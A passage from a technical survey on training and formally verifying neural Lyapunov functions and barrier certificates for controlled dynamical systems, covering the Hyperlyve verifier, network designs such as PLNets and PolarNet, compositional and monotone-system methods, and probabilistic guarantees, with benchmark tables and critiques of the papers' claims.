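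Checking a proposed V is a different problem from deciding stability. In November 2026, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues at Purdue University showed in *Hyperlyve* that checking either positivity or the decrease condition is co-NP-complete when V is a ReLU network. A "no" answer to a problem in co-NP always has a short proof. Here the proof is a counterexample, which anyone can check by evaluating the conditions at one state. No comparably short proof is known for every "yes" answer, and if one always existed, "yes" answers to every other problem in co-NP would have short proofs too.

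They assume that a counterexample can be checked exactly and quickly. This is reasonable for quadratic dynamics, which they use to show hardness, but less certain for dynamics with sines or high powers, where the only counterexample might be a state with no short exact description. In either case, the problem is at least as hard as they say.

These hardness results don't prove that a controller for a particular drone is impractical to verify. As *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* points out, such results guarantee hard cases only when the number of variables is large, and often don't show whether any exist at reasonable dimensions. They also concern the worst case, whereas training can favour networks that are easy to check, as CT-BaB does. The length of the input to the verification problem depends on the size of the network as well as the number of states, so the theorems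 don't show that the number of states causes the difficulty.

### Checking one linear piece at a time

The group's verifier, also called Hyperlyve, relies on the fact that a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so the slope of V is constant within each piece. In continuous time, this removes the main source of loose bounds described earlier, the products of an uncertain slope and an uncertain speed. The group's May paper, *HyParLyVe* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026), presented a version for networks with one hidden layer. The November version handles deeper networks and trains V in a counterexample loop, but takes the controller as given.

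The system with no polynomial Lyapunov function, x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂, is a good example and one of the group's benchmarks. On the box from −3 to 3, the function V = |x₁| + |x₂| is a ReLU network with four neurons, and its linear regions are the four quadrants.

Checking that V is positive away from the target requires only its values at the corners of each region, because a linear function on a bounded region with flat sides is lowest at a corner. In the upper right quadrant, V is 0 at the target and 3, 3 and 6 at the other corners, so it passes. The target has to be a corner because V is lowest only there.

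For the decrease condition, the slope in the upper right quadrant is (1, 1), so

V′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ − x₂

This is +3 at (3, 3), so the region fails. The upper left quadrant fails in the same way at (−3, 3), and the lower two pass. Hyperlyve would return a counterexample from each failing region. Training could then make V steeper in x₂. With V = |x₁| + 3|x₂|, V′ is −3 at both states, and all four regions pass.

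A trained network has many more regions, and Hyperlyve has to find them all:

1. Start from a state and record which neurons in the first layer are on. Each neuron's on/off boundary is a flat surface, so the pattern defines a region with flat sides.
2. Discard the boundaries that do not touch the region. The remaining sides are its facets.
3. Cross each facet by switching the neuron it belongs to. If several neurons share that boundary, switch them all. A small linear program checks that the region on the other side has an interior.
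4. Continue until every crossing leads to a region already on the list.
5. Within each region the first layer is linear, so the second layer's boundaries are flat there too. Repeat the procedure inside the region for each later layer.

Smaller regions that lie in different first-layer regions never overlap, so separate processor cores can work on them without coordinating. The boundaries between regions need care because many of them meet at the target in a Lyapunov network. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, one earlier tool gives wrong results on such networks.

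The number of regions can grow quickly with the number of states. A layer of m neurons divides n-dimensional space into at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n) regions. For 24 neurons, this limit is 301 regions with two states, 190,051 with six and 9.7 million with twelve. Hyperlyve makes all the first-layer boundaries pass through the target. For V to be positive everywhere around the target, at least n of these boundaries must be independent, which creates at least 2ⁿ regions, or 4,096 with twelve states.

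Numbers of this size are manageable. On a network with eight inputs, Hyperlyve listed 6.4 million regions in under 16 minutes on a 64-core processor, while two competing tools ran out of time after an hour. But a region can also have many corners. A twelve-dimensional cube has 4,096, so the group expects linear programs to become better than listing corners as the number of states grows.

In each region, Hyperlyve first runs a quick local search for a state where V rises. If it finds none, it computes a linear upper bound on V′ over a box that contains the region. The region usually fills only part of the box, so a linear program then finds the bound's maximum within the region. If this maximum is not negative, Hyperlyve splits the box and tries again. V contributes only fixed numbers to this calculation, so any looseness in the bound comes from the dynamics, including the controller.

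Verifiers other than Hyperlyve usually stop at the first counterexample. On an early candidate for the Lorenz equations, Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and a newer verifier called Vibecheck each found one in about two seconds. Hyperlyve continued and had found 221 after 12 seconds, one from every failing region. These serve the same purpose as the extra states FOSSIL generates around each counterexample, but they come from all over the domain.

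### What passing the test proves

*Hyperlyve* calls its certified functions "weak" Lyapunov functions, defined as positive functions that never rise. Such a function does not by itself prove convergence, since the energy of a frictionless pendulum never rises either.

The test is stricter because V has to fall at every state inside a region. That leaves the boundaries between regions, where V has a crease. The group argues that if V stayed constant along a motion, the motion would have to follow these boundaries around a closed path with corners, which smooth dynamics cannot produce. This argument is convincing for two states but not in general. With four states, the boundary between two regions has three dimensions and a level set of V inside it has at least two, so the level set could contain a smooth loop.

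A simpler argument fills the gap. The linear programs cover each region together with its boundary, so at a state on a crease, V′ is negative when computed with the slope of any adjoining region. V therefore falls whether the motion next enters one of these regions or follows its edge. This means the software checks the ordinary strict condition, and its result is stronger than the word "weak" implies.

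The proof leaves out only the states within 10⁻⁶ of the target in every coordinate, a gap too small to matter for most machines. The group reports that the excluded distance is about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL and 10⁻² for LyZNet, a tool that learns V from Zubov's equation and checks it with dReal.

The size of the certified region is a bigger problem, because a decreasing V does not keep motions inside the box being checked. Yarbrough and colleagues nevertheless state that the system is asymptotically stable throughout the box, and they count the whole box when comparing their results with the regions of attraction from other methods. One of their boxes for the system above extends from −10 to 10. A motion starting at (10, 10) leaves this box immediately, because x₁ is increasing there at a rate of 90. The function V = |x₁| + 10|x₂| passes every test on the box, yet its largest sublevel set that fits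 inside has an area of 20, compared with 400 for the box. The system does converge from every state, but the test on the box does not establish that.

### Ten states in 77 seconds, four in 53 minutes

The group's longest series of tests uses a model of an epidemic spreading among n connected groups. If xᵢ is the infected share of group i, then

xᵢ′ = −dᵢxᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)bᵢ Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ

where dᵢ is the recovery rate, bᵢ the infection rate, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if groups i and j are in contact and 0 otherwise. The target is the state with no infection, and there is no controller. The robot arm in the last row has two joints and a neural controller with four layers of 64 neurons. All times are in seconds, and each run had a limit of one hour.

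| System | States | Regions | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Hyperlyve | Hyperlyve, final check | α,β-CROWN, final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 3 | 85 | 2.6 | 150 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 13.4 |
| Epidemic | 4 | 167 | 3.1 | timeout | 6.3 | 3.2 | 15.5 |
| Epidemic | 5 | 46 | 112 | not run | 10.3 | 3.2 | 139.7 |
| Epidemic | 6 | 256 | 111 | not run | 8.3 | 3.4 | 21.8 |
| Epidemic | 7 | 131 | 642 | not run | 13 | 3.2–3.3 | timeout |
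| Epidemic | 8 | 164 | timeout | not run | 30 | 3.2–3.3 | timeout |
| Epidemic | 9 | 184 | timeout | not run | 17 | 3.2–3.3 | timeout |
| Epidemic | 10 | 107 | timeout | not run | 77 | 3.2–3.3 | timeout |
| Robot arm | 4 | 3,010 | timeout | timeout | 3,194 | 143 | timeout |

The times for FOSSIL, LyZNet and Hyperlyve are averages over successful runs and appear to cover the whole loop of training and checking. FOSSIL succeeded in four of five runs with six states and four of five with seven. The last two columns give the time for one check of a finished function.

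FOSSIL is fastest with three and four states, then slows sharply and reaches the time limit at eight. Hyperlyve's final check takes just over three seconds at every size, so the rise in its total time from 7 to 77 seconds must come from training or from repeated checks.

This looks like a way around the exponential growth, but the epidemic model is unusually easy. Infected shares cannot be negative, so a weighted total, V = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ with positive weights, is zero only at the target. For this V,

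V′ = Σⱼ xⱼ(Σᵢ cᵢbᵢaᵢⱼ − cⱼdⱼ) − Σᵢ cᵢxᵢbᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

The second sum can only make V fall. If the linearized system is stable, as it must be for the epidemic to die out (apart from a borderline case), some choice of weights makes every bracket in the first sum negative. A single linear piece therefore proves stability for any number of groups, which is also why the ten-state network is simple. Its first layer has only eight neurons, so V is constant along some directions and would be zero at states other than the target if shares could be negative. The claim about the whole domain is correct in this model because shares that start between 0 and 1 stay there.

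The robot arm is a better test of a verifier. Its accelerations involve dividing by an expression that contains cosines, and its motor torques come from the neural controller. Hyperlyve checked the 10,868 regions of V for the Lorenz equations in 12 seconds. The arm's V had fewer than a third as many regions but took 143 seconds, more than 40 times as long per region. Most of that time must therefore have gone to bounding the arm's motion.

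Dividing V into regions still helped a lot on the arm. Neither α,β-CROWN nor Vibecheck could verify the finished function within an hour, although both ran on a graphics processor. On a candidate that failed in only one region, Hyperlyve found the counterexample in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck ran out of time. However, these are all small ReLU functions trained by Hyperlyve's own loop, and Vibecheck was slightly faster than Hyperlyve on the finished Lorenz function.

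### The Lyapunov benchmark in the 2026 competition

The annual neural network verification competition runs tools from many groups on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and included LSNC-ReLU, the Lyapunov benchmark with learned 2D quadrotor dynamics mentioned earlier. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and trained its controller and V with CT-BaB. The combined network has only 275 parameters. In each of the 80 problems, a tool must determine whether the stability conditions hold in a randomly chosen band c₁ < V < c₂.

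α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to the other 12. NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT eight, but neither proved anything, even though PyRAT came third in the competition overall. Vibecheck, which came second, is the work of a team at Stony Brook University that had an AI coding agent write it over two months.

The time limits averaged 27 seconds per problem, whereas the thin band that Li and colleagues checked for a 2D quadrotor took 58 hours, although both systems have six states. Their check took longer because it used the true equations of motion and the continuous-time condition, which contains products, and because V had not been trained to be easy to bound. CT-BaB also works with the true equations in discrete time, where verifying the six-state quadrotor took 49 seconds.

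A related benchmark, cersyve, tests neural certificates of safety for systems with two to six states. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and a third tool, NeuralSAT, solved all 12 of its problems. The best tools now solve every problem in both benchmarks, so measuring further progress would require harder problems with true dynamics or more than six states.

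## Building structure into the network or using the structure of the system

Verification is easier if some of the Lyapunov conditions hold automatically, or if the system can be split into smaller ones that are checked one at a time. Networks whose form guarantees a positive V have made training more dependable, but the recent tests cover only systems with two states. Researchers have proved stability for a system with 20 states by splitting it. In one special class, they have certified systems with more than 13,000 states, although those certificates prove safety and not convergence.

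### One low point and no others

In continuous time, V′ is zero wherever the slope of V is zero, whatever the controller does. A valid V therefore has no peak, saddle or second minimum in the certified region, but requiring V to be positive does not rule these out.

Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PolarNet*, show how this can stall training. Their one-state example is V = x² + sin²(πx), which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. It rises to a peak near x = 0.56 and then dips to a second minimum near x = 0.90. If the controller learns to move the state downhill on this V, a state that starts at 0.7 moves away from the target and stops at 0.90. Yet V′ is never positive, so the Lyapunov risk is zero and gives no signal to correct the controller. A falsifier could return the state at 0.90, but adding it to the training data would not help, because the loss is zero there too. Some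 methods reduce the problem by requiring V to fall by a fixed margin.

### Three ways to build such a V

Input-convex networks give V the shape of a bowl. Layer i computes

zᵢ = ReLU(Aᵢzᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢx + bᵢ)

where no entry of Aᵢ is negative. Adding convex functions with nonnegative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying the ReLU to one, so the output h is convex in the state x. Ledesma Martin and Pauli set V = max(0, h(x) − h(0)) + ε‖x‖², which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and has no other minimum. The drawback is that every sublevel set of a convex function is convex, while a region of attraction may be bent. *Combining Neural Networks and Symbolic Regression for Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* (2024) uses a remedy by Kolter and Manek, which first passes the state through an invertible map that can bend the sets.

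Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks (PLNets), which Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024) introduced in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks*, don't have to be convex. They measure the squared distance from the target after a distortion G:

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

G has as many outputs as inputs, and the form of its layers guarantees that

μ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖G(x) − G(y)‖ ≤ ν‖x − y‖

for any two states x and y. Because of the lower bound, G never sends two states to the same output, so V is zero only at the target. V also lies between two quadratic functions, ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖². Where G is smooth, ‖∇V‖² is at least 2μ²V. This is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, and it means that the slope can vanish only at the target.

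The ratio ν/μ limits how elongated a sublevel set can be. The farthest point on its boundary is at most ν/μ times as far from the target as the nearest one. For the tilted bowl, the ratio of these distances is 2.41, so a PLNet with μ = 0.5 can represent it if ν = 2 but not if ν = 1.

PolarNet, by Zhong and colleagues, also uses the squared length of an invertible map's output, and it builds the map from coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves part of the state unchanged, then scales and shifts the rest by amounts that depend on the unchanged part. With two states, it turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, s(x₁)x₂ + t(x₁)), where s is always positive. To invert it, we subtract t and divide by s. With s = 1/√2 and t = x₁/√2, the squared length of the result is x₁² + ½(x₁ + x₂)², which is the tilted bowl again. PolarNet has no preset limit on how elongated the sets can be.

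Zhong and colleagues call PolarNet the first design to guarantee that a learned Lyapunov function has a single critical point, but smooth PLNets, which appeared two years earlier, have the same property. In Zhong and colleagues' control experiment, an existing type of network learned a Lyapunov function with several minima and the controller failed, while PolarNet with the same settings produced a controller that stabilized the whole domain. They designed this two-state system to provoke the failure, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

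### What training and the verifier still have to do

The terms for V(0) and for negative values of V disappear from the Lyapunov risk, as they do for earlier networks that are positive by construction. The decrease term remains because it depends on the dynamics and the controller as well as on V. The tilted bowl, for example, has the right shape but fails the decrease condition at (π/2, 0) when the motor is weak.

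A PLNet's lower bound also prevents training from reaching zero loss by flattening V. This could happen in the earlier one-state example with V = a|x|, where shrinking a to zero removed the violation a(0.6 − k) without improving the controller. If a cannot fall below 0.1, the violation disappears only once k reaches 0.6, so training must keep improving the controller.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli check the decrease condition with mixed-integer programs. For a PLNet, these programs are quadratic and nonconvex, so they generally take longer to solve than linear ones. One of their convex designs avoids the quadratic programs by replacing ε‖x‖² with a sum of absolute values. Once they have certified the training box, they check successive square rings around it, without retraining, until a ring fails. The table shows the average certified areas over five seeds, before and after this expansion.

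| Form of V | Pendulum, before | Pendulum, after | Path tracking, before | Path tracking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Convex network, squared term | 34 | 212 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Convex network, absolute values | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Plain ReLU network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Fixed quadratic function | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

The PLNet did best on the pendulum and passed the first exact check on all five seeds, while the plain network needed 5.4 rounds on average. Convexity alone brought no clear gain, since the convex and plain networks differed little compared with the variation between seeds. The quadratic function, which needed no training of its own, beat every network except the PLNet, but on path tracking it ended with more than twice the PLNet's area in less than half the time.

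Part of the PLNet's advantage may come from the shape of the box, since a round set fills more of a square box than a long, thin one does. In a further test with one seed, Ledesma Martin and Pauli kept μ at 0.5 and varied ν from 1 to 16. The smallest ν, which forces the sets to be nearly round, gave the largest areas on both systems. For the pendulum, the expanded area was 1,511 with ν = 1 and 232 with ν = 16.

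### Training toward a surrogate that is stable by design

Pauli and Barreau use a PLNet for V in continuous time, but give training a different target. Let F be the velocity of the state in the closed loop, and let n be the unit vector that points uphill on V. A second PLNet, ω, sets how fast the state should move downhill. The surrogate is a modified copy of the system, with velocity

F̂ = F − e n, where e = max(0, n·F + ω)

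If the state already moves downhill on V at speed ω or faster, e is zero and the surrogate moves exactly as the real system does. Otherwise, the correction adds the missing downhill speed. V falls along every motion of the surrogate, so the surrogate is stable whatever the parameters are. Training adjusts V, ω and the controller to minimize the average of e².

With the tilted bowl as V and ω = 0.1, the weak-motor pendulum at (π/2, 0) has a real velocity of (0, 0.5), which increases V at a rate of 0.158. The correction e is therefore 0.158 + 0.1 = 0.258, and the surrogate's velocity is (−0.245, 0.418). No real pendulum can move this way, because its angle cannot change while its angular speed is zero. The surrogate is only a target, and training has to change V or the controller until the real system needs no correction.

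Multiplying V by a constant changes neither n nor e, so training cannot reduce this loss by scaling V down. The controller consists of a linear controller and a correction, similar to Sontag's formula, that acts only where the linear part does not make V fall fast enough. The correction is negligible close to the target, so local stability there follows from linear theory.

For global stability, Pauli and Barreau require e to be smaller than ω at every state outside a ball in which local stability already guarantees convergence. By the definition of e, this holds exactly when n·F is negative, which means that V decreases. Their condition is therefore equivalent to the ordinary decrease condition, and it must hold over an unbounded set. They did not verify it formally, but a grid check over the training domain found violations only near the target.

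They tested two systems, each with two states, using five seeds and 24 starting states, half of them outside the training domain. Every run converged, whereas an LQR converged from only eight of the 24 states on one system. However, V is easy to find for both systems, because the LQR's quadratic function is a control Lyapunov function everywhere. Sontag's formula with that function also converged from every starting state. The tests also put no limits on the control input. On the Van der Pol oscillator, one version of the learned controller produced inputs of up to 8,614, compared with 16.9 for the LQR. Requiring a slower decrease in V far from the target cut this to 28.7 but doubled the settling time.

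Both November 2026 papers test only two-state systems, so neither shows how its method scales. In larger systems, checking the decrease condition takes the most computation, and none of these network designs removes the need for it.

### Two subsystems that disturb each other

Decomposition can make the decrease condition itself cheaper to check. Consider two subsystems with one state each:

x₁′ = −x₁ + a sin(x₂)
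x₂′ = −x₂ + b sin(x₁)

Without the coupling, both states decay, and V₁ = |x₁| and V₂ = |x₂| are Lyapunov functions for the two parts. With it, each subsystem acts as a disturbance on the other. Since the sine is never larger in size than its argument,

V₁′ ≤ −V₁ + |a|V₂
V₂′ ≤ −V₂ + |b|V₁

The pair (V₁, V₂) is called a vector Lyapunov function. Its entries don't have to fall all the time. With a = 2 and b = 0.25, for example, V₁ can rise while x₂ is large. But the state can't leave the rectangle where V₁ ≤ 3 and V₂ ≤ 1, because V₁′ is at most −3 + 2 = −1 on the sides where V₁ = 3, and V₂′ is at most −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 on the sides where V₂ = 1. The same is true of every scaled-down copy of the rectangle, so the state keeps moving into smaller copies and converges to the target.

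A rectangle like this exists whenever |a| times |b| is less than 1. This is a small-gain condition, which requires a disturbance that passes through both subsystems to come back smaller than it started. Some stable systems fail it. With a = 2 and b = −1, |a| times |b| is 2, yet the target is locally stable because the second subsystem counteracts the first. The inequalities don't capture this effect because they include only the size of the coupling, not its sign.

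We can also merge the two functions into one. For a = 2 and b = 0.25, the sum |x₁| + 3|x₂| falls at every state except the target.

### How large the network has to be

A sum of this kind fits into a much smaller network than a general V. A network may need on the order of (1/ε)ⁿ neurons to approximate a general function of n variables with bounded first derivatives to within ε. In *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality for approximating Lyapunov functions*, Grüne (2020) proved that about n^(d+1)(1/ε)^d neurons are enough if the system satisfies a small-gain condition and no subsystem has more than d states. For 12 states, subsystems with two states each and an error of 0.1, the first expression equals 10¹² and the second about 170,000.

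In the proof, each subsystem has its own small network with an error of at most ε/n. The user does not need to know how the system splits, because an extra linear layer can represent the change of coordinates that separates the parts.

The growth is still exponential in d, so the result is useful only when the parts are small. It shows that a suitable network exists but does not bound the time needed to train or verify it. It also covers only the values of V, whereas V′ depends on the slopes of V. Grüne then added a training algorithm in *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) and tested it on systems with up to ten states.

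### Trucks, drones and oscillators

Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function Vᵢ for each subsystem i. They require Vᵢ to fall whenever it is at least χ times every neighbour's V, where χ is a learned number below 1. The highest V in the network must therefore always fall. In the two-subsystem example, |x₁|/3 and |x₂| meet this requirement with χ = 0.8.

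Each condition involves only a subsystem and its neighbours, so a solution for a small network can also work for a large one. In a platoon of trucks that keep even distances, for instance, every middle truck is in the same situation. If a shared controller and V satisfy the condition for the middle trucks of a five-truck platoon, they also satisfy it for those of a 100-truck platoon.

Zhang and colleagues trained controllers on five trucks (15 dimensions) and four drones (24 dimensions), then ran them on 100 trucks and 100 drones without retraining. In these large systems, tracking errors were up to 75 percent lower than with reinforcement learning. They estimate that training a single central controller for the 100 drones would take about 250 hours.

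Zhang and colleagues checked the conditions only at sampled states, which is not a proof, so they call their functions candidates. Even a perfect solution would not bring their loss to zero, because one term penalizes a subsystem for having a high V compared with its neighbours, and some subsystem always has the highest. Verifying the condition for a middle truck would involve three trucks and up to nine numbers, however long the platoon is. For a drone inside the grid, it would involve five drones and up to 40 numbers, far more than the verifiers described earlier have handled.

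Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, did obtain a proof, for ten coupled Van der Pol oscillators with 20 states in total. These systems have no controller. They trained a V for each oscillator on its own, using Zubov's equation, and then verified the network as follows:

1. Find a small region around the target where quadratic functions and a small-gain condition prove convergence.
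2. For each pair of connected oscillators, have dReal bound the most that oscillator j can add to Vᵢ′. Call this bound gᵢⱼ.
3. Check that Vᵢ′ without the coupling, plus the sum of these bounds, is negative between an inner and an outer level of Vᵢ.
4. Repeat with other levels, so that motions pass from each set to a smaller one and finally reach the region from the first step.

Each query involves at most two oscillators, which together have four states. The first step also covers the gap around the target, so the proof establishes convergence to the target itself.

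The drawback is a smaller certified region. Even with a coupling strength of at most 0.1 and only a few connections per oscillator, Liu and colleagues had to reduce the levels to 33 percent or less of those they had certified for isolated oscillators. In a slightly denser network the best figure was 23 percent, and they could not certify any region for one of the three network sizes they tried. Adding up the worst case for every neighbour is conservative, because the worst cases may not all occur at once. The successful verifications took between 5 and 13 hours. Sum-of-squares polynomials certified smaller regions than the neural functions did.

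A sum over subsystems also has no term for energy stored in their connections, such as the lines of a power grid. *Combining Neural Networks and Symbolic Regression for Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* describes a V that includes a second network for the connections, which takes as input the states at both ends of each connection. The paper tests this V on a power system with three nodes and six states, again with no controller to learn.

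### Monotone systems with thousands of states

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (November 2026), Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour handled far larger systems by assuming that the system is monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. They trained barrier certificates, which are functions that are low at every starting state and high at every unsafe state. The function never rises past a threshold between those values as the system moves, so no motion from a starting state reaches an unsafe state.

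Freeway traffic is monotone in a standard model. As a simple illustration, let the traffic densities on two stretches of road change from (x₁, x₂) to

(0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂, 0.3x₁ + 0.5x₂)

in each step. The state (1, 1) leads to (0.8, 0.8). Every other state with densities between 0 and 1 lies below (1, 1), so its next state lies below (0.8, 0.8), and no motion can leave the square. One evaluation at the top corner has replaced a search over the whole square. With 1,000 stretches of road, one evaluation could still be enough.

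Alavi and colleagues prove that a safe monotone system always has a monotone barrier certificate, provided that raising the state never makes an unsafe state safe. Traffic congestion meets this requirement because adding cars never relieves it. Because the certificate is monotone, they can divide the states into boxes and evaluate it only at the top and bottom corners of each box. If the training loss at these corners reaches zero, the network is a valid certificate and needs no further verification. They also extend the proof to look-ahead over K steps, so that longer simulations can replace finer boxes.

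| System | States | K | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 seconds |
| Ribosomes moving along RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 seconds |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 seconds |
| Oscillators, connected like a power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 seconds |

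For the oscillators, training also produced the controller. Both baselines failed on every system in the table. FOSSIL 2.0 did not converge within 12 hours, and a method based on Lipschitz bounds ran out of memory because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially, to at least about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for the traffic network. On the population model, FOSSIL succeeded with two states but failed with three.

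These results show how much monotonicity helps, but they do not compare the training methods fairly, since neither baseline uses that property. For systems without a controller to learn, a network may not be necessary. Suppose one simulated run starts above all the initial states, with every disturbance at its maximum. If it stays safe for K steps and ends below its starting point, every lower run is also safe for those K steps. The same argument then applies to each later block of K steps, so the lower runs stay safe forever.

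In every row of the table, the number of queries equals n + 3K + 1, so it grows linearly with the number of states n when K is fixed. But Alavi and colleagues guarantee linear growth only if the number of boxes does not increase with n, and even a small system can need many boxes. A traffic model with two states needed 103,000 boxes with K = 1.

### Why pendulums and drones do not fit

Traffic, queues, some chemical reactions and some populations are monotone because more of one quantity never leads to less of another. Coupled oscillators are monotone while their phases stay close together. A balanced pendulum is not monotone, because the controller must push back harder the further the pendulum leans, so a larger lean x₁ lowers x₂ at the next step. A drone that holds its position is not monotone for the same reason.

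Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, and conclude that assuming monotonicity loses little generality. The embedding tracks an upper and a lower bound on each state, and these bounds can be much too loose. The linearized pendulum with u = −2x₁ − 2x₂ returns to upright, but the gap between its bounds eventually grows by about 51 percent per unit of time. All the systems in the paper's table are monotone without an embedding.

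Small-gain conditions suit fleets of vehicles and weakly connected power grids, where each part is stable, or can be made stable, on its own. A quadrotor is harder to split. Six of its states describe position and velocity and the other six describe tilt and rotation, but the position returns to the target only because the drone tilts in response. Without that coupling, the position part has no Lyapunov function. Measuring the tilt relative to the tilt that the position requires can solve this problem, but each part would still have six states, as many as the largest quadrotor models that the neural methods described earlier have verified with full state feedback.

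## Giving up part of the guarantee, or the neural certificate (2024 to 2026)

No method described so far has proved stability for a twelve-state drone with its true equations of motion. Some researchers have responded by changing the task. They accept a guarantee that holds with high probability, certify an already trained controller, or write V as a short formula instead of a neural network.

### What a probabilistic guarantee covers

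Suppose V and the controller are fixed, and we check the decrease condition at a million random states in some region. If V falls at all of them, the states that violate the condition probably make up a small share of the region. If that share were more than 21 in a million, the chance that every sample missed them would be below one in a billion.

A guarantee of this kind is called probably approximately correct (PAC). Here, up to a share ε = 0.000021 of states may still violate the condition, and the probability that an unlucky draw has made this claim false is δ = 10⁻⁹. The approach scales well because the calculation does not depend on the number of state variables.

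The weakness is that a few bad states can keep many motions from reaching the target. Suppose a system has one state variable x between 0 and 2, which moves towards the target at 0 except between 0.499 and 0.501, where it moves away. With V = x², only 0.1 percent of the states violate the decrease condition. Yet every motion that starts above 0.501 gets stuck at 0.501, so about 75 percent of the starting states never reach the target. Simulating whole motions, as Li and colleagues did for their twelve-state quadrotor, would reveal this failure almost immediately, because it bounds the share of starting states that fail.

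### Certificates for systems with random noise

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, apply PAC guarantees to systems that random noise pushes around continuously. Their certificates do not prove stability. They bound the probability that the system reaches a goal before it enters an unsafe set. The function V has to be

- at least 0 everywhere,
- at most 1 at every starting state,
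- at least β at every unsafe state,
- falling on average at every state outside the goal and the unsafe set.

Because V is never negative and falls on average, the chance that it ever climbs from 1 to β is at most 1/β. With β = 20, the system therefore reaches the goal safely at least 95 percent of the time.

Kong and colleagues train V in two ways. One, like CT-BaB, trains on guaranteed bounds over small cells, and a loss of zero is a proof. The other starts from a trained network and adjusts only its last layer, so that the conditions hold at every one of N random states. The output of V is linear in those last weights, which makes this a linear program. To reach a given ε and δ with d weights, it needs

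N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε

samples. The d appears because the program fits V to the same samples that it uses as evidence. The theorem also requires a convex problem, so it would not cover retraining the whole network or the controller.

The table compares the two methods on a model with linear average motion and noise that grows with the state.

| States | Bounds on every cell | One million samples |
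|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 seconds | 92 seconds |
| 3 | 11 minutes | 93 seconds |
| 4 | 71 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 5 | 32 hours | 31 seconds |
| 10 | not run | 94 seconds |

The sampling time rises with the number of weights in the last layer, which was larger in the runs with two, three and ten states. The original networks failed at one or more samples in every case, so the final adjustment was necessary.

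For the ten-state system, ε is 0.00013 and the stated probability of success is 99.9994 percent. This probability is valid only if the conditions also hold at any states the sampling missed. In ten dimensions, those states could fill a box 41 percent as wide as the region in every direction. When Kong and colleagues trained the controller and certificate together with a full proof, the largest system they handled had three states. It was a tilt-rotor aircraft changing from hover to forward flight, and it took 23 hours.

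### SCORE and the 500-state test

Counting violations ignores how close V′ comes to zero at the states that pass. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, use those values to estimate the highest V′ anywhere in the region. If that maximum is negative, V falls everywhere. Their method works as follows:

1. Start many searches at random states. Each one climbs towards higher V′, with some random noise added to every step.
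2. Divide the searches into blocks and keep the highest final value in each block.
3. Fit these block maxima with a distribution that has a location μ, a scale σ and a negative shape parameter ξ. This distribution has an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ, which serves as the estimate of the true maximum.
4. Repeat the fit on resampled data to get an upper confidence limit. Accept the region if this limit is below zero and the data pass a test of fit.

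The distribution comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The method also needs a separate proof for a small sublevel set around the target, where V′ approaches zero.

On the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two states, a sum-of-squares polynomial gave a proven region that covered 95 percent of the true region of attraction. SCORE, which gives a weaker, statistical guarantee, accepted 83 percent with the same polynomial and 37 percent with a simpler V that Zanotta and colleagues trained.

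Its strongest result is on a large system. Zanotta and colleagues tested how many states each method could handle in ten minutes on a linear system in which every state affects the others.

| Method | Most states |
|---|---|
| Network trained on Zubov's equation, with an SMT solver | 2 |
| Input-convex network, with an SMT solver | 2 |
| Simpler neural Lyapunov function, with an SMT solver | 10 |
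| Sum of squares | 20 |
| SCORE | 500 |

A linear system needs none of these tools. Solving the Lyapunov equation PA + AᵀP = −Q for 500 states takes about a second on an ordinary computer and proves convergence from every starting state. The test therefore shows how the tools scale with the number of states, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform on nonlinear systems with 500 states. The sum-of-squares limit probably comes from the choice to allow polynomials of higher degree. A quadratic V is enough here, and the program for it needs matrices with only as many rows as there are states, which solvers can handle well beyond 20 states.

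The nominal confidence for the 500-state system was 99.99 percent, but this depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The searches have to run long enough to represent every high peak of V′ in the right proportion. If they all miss a narrow peak where V′ is positive, the fitted limit describes only the lower peaks, and the test of fit can still pass. In 500 dimensions, if the region around one peak is half as wide as the region around another, it has only about 10⁻¹⁵⁰ times the volume. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is conditional without a bound on how quickly the searches spread out.

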